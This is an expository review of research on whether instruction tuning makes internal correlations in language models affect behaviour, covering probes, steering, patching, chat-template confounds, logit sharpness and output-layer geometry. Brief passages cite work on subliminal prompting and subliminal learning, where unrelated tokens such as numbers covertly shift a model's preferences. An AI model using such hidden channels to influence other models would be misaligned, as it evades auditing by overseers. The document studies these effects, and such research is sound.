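# Does instruction tuning make correlations inside a language model affect its behaviour?

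## What the question asks

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and it learns associations from the text it is trained on, such as one between Holi, the Hindu spring festival, and Indian identity. When asked whether an Indian or a Cambodian person has more to do with Holi, a model will usually pick the Indian. The association may or may not affect the model's choice when it is asked to pick one of them to speak about Holi at a festival, told that they are equally experienced, and allowed to answer "either". Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, put both kinds of question to eight models. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, picked the associated identity on 89% of the knowledge questions but only 26% of the decisions.

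Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Does it also make such associations count in what the model does? That is harder to answer than it sounds, because "association" and "count" each have several meanings. (Whether a festival *should* prefer the Indian speaker is a separate matter, and nothing here depends on it.)

### How a model gets from text to an answer

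The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then updates the vector at each position. The vector at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*.

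After the last layer comes the *output layer*, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the final hidden state gives that token's score, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

logit(t) = u(t) · N(h)

probability(t) = exp(logit(t)) / sum of exp(logit(s)) over all tokens s

Here h is the hidden state at the last position, N is a rescaling step and u(t) is the row for token t. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The *readout* is the whole computation from the hidden states to an answer. Two models can hold the same information about Holi at layer 15 and still answer differently if their later layers use it differently.

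### What each stage of training does

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists the usual training stages as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and alignment from human preference data. In pretraining, the model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and each update lowers its loss, the sum of −log P(next token | everything before it). If "Holi" and "India" often occur together, a model that predicts one from the other has a lower loss, so pretraining favours learning this link. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

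Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of loss but trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, a person or another model marks one of two answers as better, and the updates make that answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the updates favour those that score well. The score may come from an automatic check, as for a sum in arithmetic, or from a second model trained on human preferences, in which case preference training and reinforcement learning overlap. Strictly, "instruction tuning" means only the supervised step. But the *tuned models* that companies release have often gone through all of these, so a difference between a base model and its tuned version is not enough to show which one caused it.

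### Three things called an internal correlation

The simplest such correlation is a similarity between two rows of the output layer. In an example with invented numbers, the row for "owl" is (3, 4) and the row for "087" is (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Ignoring the rescaling step, adding a tenth of the owl row to the hidden state raises the logit of "owl" by 2.5 and that of "087" by 2.4, although owls have nothing to do with the number. Researchers call this kind of link token entanglement. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, reports that earlier work on a model of about one billion parameters found that row similarity identifies the numbers that influence an animal preference, and that the similarity persists even where the base and tuned versions behave differently.

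Concepts wider than a single token need another measure, the cosine between *concept directions*. A concept direction is the average hidden state over many prompts in which the concept is present, minus the average over prompts in which it is absent. The cosine between two directions measures how similarly the model represents the two concepts. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 16 psychological traits, such as loneliness and life satisfaction. Each prompt contained a set of questionnaire answers, with the items for one trait at their maximum or minimum and all the others random. They then compared the cosines between the directions with the correlations between the same traits among 272 Taiwanese students. The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in the tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and at 0.13 in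 its base version.

Quantities decoded from hidden states can also be correlated across many prompts, whatever the angle between any two directions. Researchers decode them with a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict some quantity from hidden states. Hsu and colleagues gave each model one student's answers to one questionnaire, asked it an item from another, and trained a probe to predict the response from the hidden state just before the model answered. Across the 272 students, the decoded scores for loneliness and life satisfaction are correlated as the real ones are, but more strongly. On a scale where 1 means as strong as the human correlations, the strength of the decoded correlations was 1.63 in the base 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.70 in the tuned one.

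In the same pair of Llama models, the match between trait directions and the human pattern rose from −0.06 before tuning to 0.37 after. Tuning therefore changed one correlation a lot and another very little within a single study, so anyone claiming that "the correlation was already there" has to specify which correlation they mean.

### Decodable, predictive, causal

The weakest claim is that a correlation can be decoded. Hsu and colleagues showed that their probe detected a real signal by shuffling the hidden states among students, which reduced the figure of 1.70 to 0.25. They also ran the probe on artificial data with known correlations and found that it exaggerates them by an amount that depends on how noisy the data are. Because uneven exaggeration could hide a real difference, the near-equality of 1.63 and 1.70 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. A probe can also extract information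 that the model never uses.

A stronger claim is that the correlation predicts behaviour. Hsu and colleagues found that, across 14 models, the more closely a model's trait directions resembled the human pattern, the more its answers exaggerated the human correlations (r = 0.68). But the large tuned models score high on both measures, and tuning could have raised each separately. Controlling for model size gave r = 0.69, but that calculation did not control for tuning. Among the seven base models, r was 0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models.

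The strongest claim is that the correlation causes behaviour, and testing it requires changing the model's internal state. *Steering* means adding a concept direction to the hidden states while the model runs. *Patching* means replacing part of one run's internal state with the matching part from another run. Velmurugan's patching experiment shows that reading hidden states without changing them can miss a causal difference between models. He told two tuned Llama-3.1 models that they loved a certain number, asked for their favourite animal, and copied the hidden state at the answer position from one number's prompt into another's. When he did this halfway through the network, the 70-billion-parameter model's animal scores mostly followed the copied state (a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would be complete control), while the 8-billion model's hardly did (0.04). But when he only read the hidden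 states through the output layer at every depth, the two models scored nearly the same on a summary measure (0.27 and 0.26).

Even patching can fail to show that a particular correlation affects the output. The final hidden state determines the logits, so replacing all of it is bound to change the answer, whichever correlations it contains. A better test changes one concept and measures the effect on another, for example by increasing loneliness in the hidden states and checking whether the answers about life satisfaction fall. Hsu and colleagues tried this on the tuned Llama 8B. The side effects resembled the human correlations when the directions were fitted by regression (r = 0.28, p = 0.009), but the resemblance was not statistically significant when they were simple differences of means (r = 0.14, p = 0.216). They call the experiment exploratory and do not claim that it shows a causal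 path. An internal correlation is *behaviourally active* when changing it, or the state that carries it, changes the model's output, which is what "affect" means in this report's question.

### Four rival answers

When a tuned model acts on an association and its base version seems not to, there are at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Inside the models | In their text | Under intervention |
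|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning creates the correlation | Only the tuned model has it | The base model shows no association, whatever the format of the prompt | Removing it changes the tuned model's answers; the base model has nothing to remove |
| Tuning strengthens the correlation | Both have it, the tuned model more | Both show the association, the base model faintly | The same parts of the network carry it in both; raising it to the tuned level in the base model brings out the behaviour |
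| Tuning leaves the correlation alone and changes the readout | Both have it about equally | Only the tuned model shows the association, even when the prompt suits a base model | The same push on the hidden states moves only the tuned model's answers |
| The base model already acts on it and the test misses this | Both have it about equally | The base model shows the association once the prompt suits a text predictor | The same push moves both models' outputs, once the measure is fair to both |

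Each explanation already has some support. The trait directions that Hsu and colleagues measured suggest creation, since all seven base models scored 0.14 or less, though the directions in the small models were too unreliable for a low score to mean much. Floro and Benedetto argue for strengthening, because in their experiments the same few attention heads carry part of the cultural link before and after tuning, and the effect on the model's choice is far larger after tuning. The correlations that Hsu and colleagues decoded fit a changed readout, because they were about equal in the two Llama models while the correlations in the models' answers rose from 1.00 to 1.35.

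A changed readout and a failed test are the hardest to tell apart, because we would expect to see the same thing inside the model in either case. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, for example, Xu (2026) extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy from seven pairs of base and tuned models, and steered each model with it. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for the quality of the analogy, for fluency and for following the instruction. Xu combined these grades with a harmonic mean, which a single low grade pulls down. Gemma-2-9B reached 1.36 as a base model and 3.90 after tuning. Xu concludes that the direction exists in the base model but does nothing there.

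But the Gemma base models scored about 1.2 for following instructions, with or without steering, so even perfect fives for analogy and fluency would have given a combined score of only about 2.4. A base model that wrote excellent analogies in a rambling document would have seemed unresponsive to steering on this test. Xu acknowledges the problem and offers a second measure without this ceiling, the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution over next tokens differs from another. Steering moved the base model's distribution by at most 0.018 at any layer, against 0.094 for the tuned model at its best layer. This favours a changed readout, at least for Gemma. The base version of Qwen-2.5-14B scored nearly as high as the tuned version, 3.05 against 3.14. Xu attributes the similar scores to the instruction data that Alibaba mixed into Qwen's pretraining, in which case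 the base model had already been partly trained to follow instructions.

More than one explanation can also hold for the same model, depending on the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how a base and a tuned model represent eight features of the text they process. On text that the tuned model had not written, its internal directions largely agreed with the base model's, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all features but one. On its own output, every cosine was negative. An experimenter who feeds both models the same Wikipedia passages could conclude that tuning changes little inside the model, and miss the change that appears on the tuned model's own output. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues to support the view that tuning does change the model internally, by altering attention heads and rotating the representations in feed-forward layers.

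### The superficial alignment hypothesis

For some years, many researchers' default answer was the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. Their evidence was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further and suggested that prompting alone, with no change to the weights, could get strong performance from a base model.

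In the Holi example, the hypothesis supports the changed readout, in which pretraining supplies the link and tuning determines when the model uses it in an answer. The hypothesis is also compatible with the view that the base model already acts on the link, especially if a good prompt is enough to show this. It fits poorly with the view that tuning creates the link. But none of the LIMA evidence comes from measuring a model's internals. It shows that a little tuning can change behaviour a lot, which a new internal correlation could also explain.

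Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model given only the superficial part of what alignment teaches still fell short of the fully aligned model, most clearly on school mathematics and a test of truthfulness. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics were debating different claims. They instead measure the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a set score on a task. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. Pretrained models could usually reach their best scores only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and further training reduced the length needed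 by several orders of magnitude.

In this form the hypothesis looks fairly plausible, but we can infer little from it about any single association. The 151 kilobytes could hold a new rule about when to use an existing link between a festival and a nationality, or a new link.

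## Choosing a base model and a tuned model to compare

To decide between the four explanations, researchers compare a base model with its tuned version and attribute the difference to tuning. This only works if nothing else differs, but usually the two models get different prompts, one rarely gives a usable answer, or the "base" model has already been trained on many instructions. Any of these problems can produce a difference that has little to do with tuning, or hide one that tuning caused, but most are easy to check for.

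### The prompt

Developers train a tuned model on conversations in a *chat template*, a markup whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model often cannot handle this markup. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried chat-formatted prompts on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, and got gibberish. They therefore gave the base model plain text and the tuned model the template. They then counted how often certain words appeared in answers to open questions like "what fascinates you?". "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. They note that this comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the format.

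The prompt format can matter as much as the tuning. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and tuned models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to describe themselves. He ran the tuned models both on plain text and with the chat template, and had another model judge the answers.

| Share of answers that | Base model, plain text | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, chat template |
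|---|---|---|---|
| disclaim ("I'm just an AI") | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Tuning makes models almost three times as likely to claim feelings when the base and tuned models are both given plain text. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that tuning makes models less likely to claim them.

The template changes the hidden states too. Maczan averaged the middle-layer states in each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the tuned model with its template. On plain text, the tuned model was on average only 38% of the way along this line, so most of the distance came from the template. He treats this as supporting evidence only, because the averages combine every difference between the conditions.

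The obvious remedy is to give both models the same plain text, and then run the tuned model with its template as a separate control. *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to identify related models from their outputs, recommends dropping the template for this sort of comparison, and doing so raised its accuracy by 1–3%. The control is still worth running, because the template can also make a tuned model score worse. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on a set of 200 mathematics questions in all six models tested, with the content of the prompt unchanged. The template also has to be the model's own. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a small Portuguese-language model had an average confidence of 0.656 with the format from its training and 0.347 with formats from other model families.

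Plain text can also skew the comparison, because a base model may follow a bare question with more questions. A few worked examples solve this, since a base model that has just read two questions with answers will probably answer the third. Both models should get these examples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives its base models two worked examples but its tuned models only an instruction inside the template, so the two kinds of model again get different prompts.

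*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how much the prompt format can matter. The tuned Qwen 2.5 scored 0.540 in the main experiment, which used the chat template, but 0.317 in another experiment that used the base model's format. The base model scored about 0.2. About two thirds of the apparent effect of tuning therefore came from the format, though this estimate is rough because the runs were separate.

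Some researchers leave the base model out. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives no scores for its base models before further training, because they have no chat template. This avoids a false difference between the base and tuned models, but it also prevents any comparison of them.

### The answer format

Many experiments present numbered options and record which number gets the highest logit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this with survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B all favoured option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. This reflects a bias towards a number or position rather than a political view, so Liu and colleagues did not analyse the base models' answers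 as preferences.

An experimenter who overlooked the base models' tendency to pick the first answer would have concluded that they had no opinions and that tuning created them. If the Democratic answer had come first more often than not, the experimenter would have concluded that the base models favoured Democratic answers.

A strong habit of picking one position can also hide a real preference between answers. Suppose a base model adds 3 to the logit of whichever option comes first, and prefers answer X to answer Y by 0.2. Option 1 leads by 3.2 when X is first and by 2.8 when Y is first, so the model picks it both times, with probabilities of 96% and 94%. Half the difference between the two leads gives the preference of 0.2. It therefore helps to ask every question in both orders and compare logits instead of picks, which works as long as the habit is equally strong in both orders. Worked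 examples whose answers are spread evenly over the option numbers should also weaken the habit.

In most of their multi-stage experiments, Liu and colleagues first taught the base models the format by fine-tuning them on a corpus in which the two groups' opinions were equally common. After this step, the models usually favoured neither group by much, and the final stage of training started from these models. The drawback is that the starting point is no longer a base model.

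### Unusable answers

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system's welfare, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Two of the models were tuned from the same base model, Llama 3.1-70B, one by Meta and the other, Hermes 3, by Nous Research. Their preferences correlated at r = 0.05. The Meta model's preferences correlated at r = 0.60 with those of a DeepSeek model that shares no weights with it. These results seem to show that tuning determines a model's preferences and that the base weights hardly matter.

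Hung could score only 37.1% of Hermes's responses, compared with 91.1% of Llama's. About a third of Hermes's responses hit the length limit. Its preferences correlated at no more than 0.26 with those of any other model, as we would expect if they were mostly noise. Hung says the design cannot distinguish noise from disagreement, and suggests raising the limit and rerunning the pair. Both models are also tuned, so even a clean result would compare two kinds of tuning without showing what either changed in the base model.

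Noise lowers a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here a model's reliability is the correlation between its answers on two runs. If Hermes had a reliability of 0.1 and Llama 0.9 (invented numbers), a true correlation of 0.6 between their answers would show up as 0.18. A low correlation between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reliability of each. A base model that rambles past the length limit would have a reliability as low as Hermes's in this example, or lower.

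Discarding the unusable answers does not fix this, because how often a model fails depends on the prompt. Hung used five prompt formats, and answers were usable 71.9% of the time in one that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes, against 92.3% in one that graded the intensity of an outcome in words. If unusable answers are discarded, the two models' scores may be based on different questions. It is safer to compare only the questions to which both models gave usable answers, and to report how many there were.

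Asking questions in more formats improves reliability more than repeating them. In the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the variation specific to a model's preferences changed with the format. Hung estimates that doubling the number of repeats would raise the reliability of a model's preferences from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516.

### What the base model has already read

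A base model's pretraining text may itself contain instructions. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes rewriting ordinary documents as instructions with answers, about three per document, and pretraining models of 1.8 billion parameters on the result. The larger of its two datasets has about 300 billion tokens. These are base models by the usual definition, even though they learned from instructions. The same experiments include models pretrained on the original documents, and comparing the two kinds would be an unusually clean test of how instruction data affects an association.

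We know less about the popular open models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that the base versions of Llama and Mistral may have been trained on text from other language models. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such text, but OpenAI has not released the weights, so outside researchers cannot measure its hidden states.

Xu attributes Qwen 2.5's steering results to instruction data in pretraining, and classifies Gemma 2 as a family pretrained without such data. The directions for analogy are consistent with this explanation, since the cosine similarity between the base and tuned versions peaks above 0.93 in the Qwen pairs and stays below 0.66 in the Gemma pairs. But the two families differ in many other ways, and anyone choosing between them should check what Google and Alibaba report about their pretraining data before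 relying on Xu's classification.

This problem tends to hide a difference between the models, while the others often create a false one. If the base model has already learned from instructions, it will resemble the tuned model, and a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the tuning started early. A base model that responds to a chat template with gibberish may still have learned from instructions. The instruction data in *FineInstructions* uses the plain words "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and a model trained on such data could still fail on a chat template's special tokens.

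### What happened to the tuned model

Liu and colleagues trained their models in five ways. One used only supervised fine-tuning, and the others added DPO (a preference-training method), GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method), or both in either order. On the questions the training data covered, the models' opinions were usually more lopsided than the data. The training method affected the size of this exaggeration more than the choice of model did, and even swapping the order of DPO and GRPO changed the result.

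Released models have usually been through several stages of tuning, so it is better to choose a family whose developers publish the model after each stage. The main candidates are OLMo and Tülu, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, for instance, could start its reinforcement learning from a version of Tülu 3 that had been through DPO. If the claim is about instruction tuning in the strict sense, the base model should be compared with the version published straight after supervised fine-tuning.

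The content of the instructions matters too. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open base model with published training data and two tuned versions, one trained on human-written instructions and the other on templates and ChatGPT-generated instructions. If an association affected only the second version's behaviour, we should suspect its instruction data before concluding anything about instruction tuning in general.

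Experimenters have the most control when they tune the base model themselves, because they then know exactly what training turned one model into the other. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) takes public base models and tunes them on 37 existing tasks, rewritten as instructions. The result may not carry over to commercial assistants, whose training is longer and more varied.

### Sharpness

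Even a well-matched pair can mislead if the tuned model simply has larger logits. Take two answers, X and Y, with X ahead by 0.2. For two options, the softmax function reduces to

probability(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Suppose a model is choosing between X and Y, and its logit for X is 0.2 higher than its logit for Y. It then gives X a probability of 55% and Y 45%. If we multiply all the logits by ten, the gap becomes 2 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. A model with these larger logits looks far more influenced by whatever favours X, although it ranks the options in the same order.

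Interventions have the same problem. Suppose that a push on the hidden states widens the gap by half in both models:

| | Original logits | Logits ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before and after the push | 0.2 → 0.3 | 2 → 3 |
| Change in the gap | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in the probability of X | 2.5 points | 7.2 points |
| KL divergence | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Change as a share of the original gap | 50% | 50% |
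| Preferred answer | X | X |

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing hidden states changes the logits more in tuned models than in base models. On its own, this result could be due entirely to tuned models having sharper output distributions. Sharpness also affects KL divergence, as the table shows. Xu's KL figure for Gemma was about five times higher after tuning, but in the two-option example, logits a little over twice as large would produce a similar increase.

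One safeguard is to compare *ranks*, either which answer comes first or how the whole order changes. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the ranks, but comparing ranks also misses any real change too small to reorder the answers.

A *normalised effect* keeps the size. It divides the change by something that grows with the logits, such as their spread across the options or the effect of a random push of the same strength. (The original gap works in the table, but it is a bad choice when the gap is close to zero.)

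A third approach is to *match the entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options, and here it is 0.99 bits for the first model and 0.53 for the second. The experimenter divides the lower-entropy model's logits by a constant chosen so that the two models have the same average entropy on unrelated prompts, then compares the associations. In the example, the constant is ten, and the difference in associations disappears.

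Liu and colleagues encountered the same issue when DPO made their models confident regardless of the mix of opinions in the training data. The researchers warn that the five routes may rank differently if scored on the full distribution of answers instead of the top one.

Sharpness still affects behaviour, since a user who samples from the second model will get X 88% of the time. But larger logits strengthen every preference the model has. To claim that tuning made one particular association affect behaviour, we need to show that it grew more than the others.

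### A short checklist

- Give both models the same plain text and the same worked examples. Run the tuned model's own chat template as a separate condition.
- Put the options in both orders, and check how often each model picks option 1 before reading anything into its answers.
- Use several question formats. Report each model's share of usable answers and how well its answers correlate with its own on a second run.
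- Look in the developers' reports for instruction data in the pretraining text.
- Use the version from straight after supervised fine-tuning if it exists, and otherwise say "post-training" instead of "instruction tuning".
- Next to any raw change in logits, probabilities or KL divergence, report a measure that larger logits alone cannot move.

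## Measuring correlations in the output layer

The output layer is the easiest place to look for an internal correlation. Its rows are fixed weights, so an experimenter can compare them without writing prompts or dealing with chat templates and unusable answers. Interpreting a similarity between two rows is harder.

### How one token raises another

Write h for the final hidden state after the rescaling step, so that the logit of token t is u(t) · h. Suppose the earlier layers move h by an amount α along the row of token a. The logit of another token b then changes by

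u(b) · (h + α u(a)) − u(b) · h = α u(a) · u(b)

So b's logit rises with a's whenever the dot product of their rows is positive.

In an example vocabulary of 1,002 tokens, every logit starts at 0, so each token has a probability of 0.10%. Every row has length 1, the rows of tokens a and b have a cosine of 0.6, and the other 1,000 rows are orthogonal to a's row. Moving 2 units along a's row raises the probability of b to exp(1.2) / (1,000 + exp(2) + exp(1.2)), or 0.33%.

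| Move along a's row | Logit of a | Logit of b | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.73% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 5.12% | 1.03% |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 72.7% | 2.96% |

If a base model moves its state by 2 and the tuned model moves it by 4, b is about three times as likely in the tuned model, although the two output layers are identical. Tuning can therefore strengthen the effect of a fixed correlation just by moving the hidden state further. This may explain a finding from earlier work, reported by Velmurugan, that row similarity can persist even where the base and tuned versions behave differently.

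A sharper output distribution can produce the same numbers, though. Doubling every logit after a move of 2 gives exactly the logits after a move of 4, so the comparison with unrelated preferences is still necessary.

The same row correlation can also look negligible in one answer format and decisive in another. The probability of b peaks at about 3% and then falls, because a takes nearly all of the probability. At a move of 12, b has only 0.8%. But if the question rules out a, perhaps because a is an animal and the answer must be a number, b gets 57% of the remaining probability.

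Why would training move the state along a's row in the first place? The fastest way to raise the probability of a is to move h in the direction u(a) − ū, where ū is the average row, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. For a small step of size ε, the effect on b is

change in log P(b) ≈ ε (u(a) − ū) · (u(b) − ū)

The formula is an approximation because training adjusts the weights and moves h only indirectly. It is consistent with Madl's (2026) finding in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that tokens with similar rows tend to rise together even when the training never targets one of them. The formula also subtracts the average row from both rows, which a raw cosine does not.

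### Why raw cosines mislead

Adding the same vector c to every row of the output layer changes every logit by c · h, where h is the hidden state. Softmax cancels this shared amount, so the probabilities stay the same for any h. But the cosine between two rows can change completely. In the earlier example, the rows for "owl" and "087" were (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a cosine of 0.96. Subtracting (3, 3) from every row in the vocabulary leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0. Subtracting (3.5, 3.5) gives a cosine of −1.

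We therefore can't tell from the 0.96 whether "owl" raises "087" relative to other tokens, because that depends on where the other rows are. In the example with 1,002 tokens, the cosine of 0.6 was informative only because the other rows had a cosine of 0 with a's row.

A second problem is that a change of coordinates can alter the cosine between two tokens' rows without changing any logits. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two rows have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first number in every row and divide the first number in every hidden state by three, all the logits stay the same. A hidden state of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), for example, and the first two tokens still get logits of 4 and 2. But their rows are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. This could happen in a real model, because the rescaling step usually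 multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and the number for the first coordinate could be divided by three.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws the general conclusion that if rewriting the parameters changes a quantity but not what the model computes, the quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the model. By this standard, a raw cosine between two output rows is usually not a property of the model.

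Both kinds of change preserve some properties of the rows. For example, if the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", the two steps stay parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

Cosines are hard to compare across models because their typical values differ. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed cosines between the input vectors of tokens in dozens of open models. In one group of models, the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and in the other, cosines clustered around zero. A cosine of 0.3 between "Holi" and "India" would stand out in the second group but could be below average in the first.

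Training settings also affect the rows of the output matrix. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with varied settings and up to 75 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, strongly affected how evenly the output matrix used its dimensions. This evenness correlated with the average cosine between rows. The researchers recommend comparing such measures only across models with matched training settings.

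Cosines between output-layer rows are easier to compare between a base model and its tuned version than between separately trained models, because tuning starts from the base model's coordinates. But the cosines may still change because tuning uses a different batch size or weight decay from pretraining, or because it adds the same vector to every row, which doesn't affect the output probabilities. A good control is to train the base model further on ordinary text with the tuning settings and measure how much the cosines change.

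### Centring and the causal inner product

The simplest remedy is *centring*, subtracting the average row from every row before taking cosines. All three versions of the owl example then give the same answer. But centring doesn't correct for changes of coordinates. In the four-token example, the average row is already zero, so centring leaves the cosine after the change at 0.8.

Centring also assumes that the average over the vocabulary is a sensible zero point, even though it gives a fragment of computer code as much weight as "the". An experimenter could instead weight each token by its probability, as in the formula for a small training step, but the result would then depend on the prompt.

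Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a remedy for the coordinates, the *causal inner product*. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. One example is a word's language and its gender, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They then look for a way of measuring angles in which such concepts are orthogonal. Their practical version is

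⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output rows. This is the same as first stretching and squeezing the space until the rows vary equally in every direction, which is called *whitening*, and then taking ordinary dot products. In the four-token example, tripling the first coordinate raises its variance from 1 to 9. The new inner product of the first two rows is (3 × 3)/9 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, just as it was before the change. In general, if someone multiplies every row by an invertible matrix B, the covariance becomes BΣBᵀ and the Bs cancel.

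Centring and whitening work together. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the combined change as

g(t) = A(u(t) − u₀)

ℓ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ h

where u₀ is a constant vector. The dot product of g(t) and ℓ is (u(t) − u₀) · h, which differs from the original logit only by an amount shared by all tokens, so the probabilities stay the same.

Park and colleagues require independent concepts to be orthogonal under the causal inner product, which is a choice about how to measure angles. Their practical version computes the covariance over tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, so rare tokens again count as much as common ones. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the rows hardly vary, and some of those may be noise.

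*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, raises a more serious objection. It reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. An extreme case helps to explain why. If a vocabulary had only one more token than the model has dimensions, centring and whitening would generally give every pair of rows exactly the same slightly negative cosine, whatever the model had learned. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions (Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions), but unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

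A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. A value well above that of random pairs of equally common tokens is better evidence of a link. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable, and structured departures from zero as leftover association.

When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it makes sense to compute the average row and the covariance once, from the base model, and use them for both. Otherwise the score for two unchanged rows could differ between the models only because tuning changed other rows. If the results differ when each model gets its own covariance, the experimenter should report both sets of results.

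### Tied and untied embeddings

A language model needs vectors for the tokens it reads and rows for the tokens it might write. A *tied* model uses one matrix for both, and an *untied* model uses two. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) note in *To See the Unseen* that the Gemma 3 models are tied. Guha found that nearly all the models with high average cosines were tied, though tying doesn't fully explain which models have high averages.

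In a tied model, tuning the row for "Holi" changes both the word's input representation and the probability that the model outputs it. Similar rows are also similar inputs, so a correlation between rows may predict behaviour through its effect on the input rather than the output layer. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can copy the matrix, use the copy only for output, and edit only that copy. The argument about adding one vector to every row also requires a separate output matrix, because the addition leaves the output probabilities unchanged but would change every input in a tied model.

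### Does tuning change the rows?

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compares the output layers of two base models with those of their tuned versions, using singular value decomposition. This method splits a matrix into patterns, each with a size called its *singular value*. Here, each pattern has a direction in hidden-state space and a score for every token, which measures how much a push in that direction raises the token's logit. For each of the 30 largest patterns, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores and averaged the cosines between those tokens' rows in the output layer.

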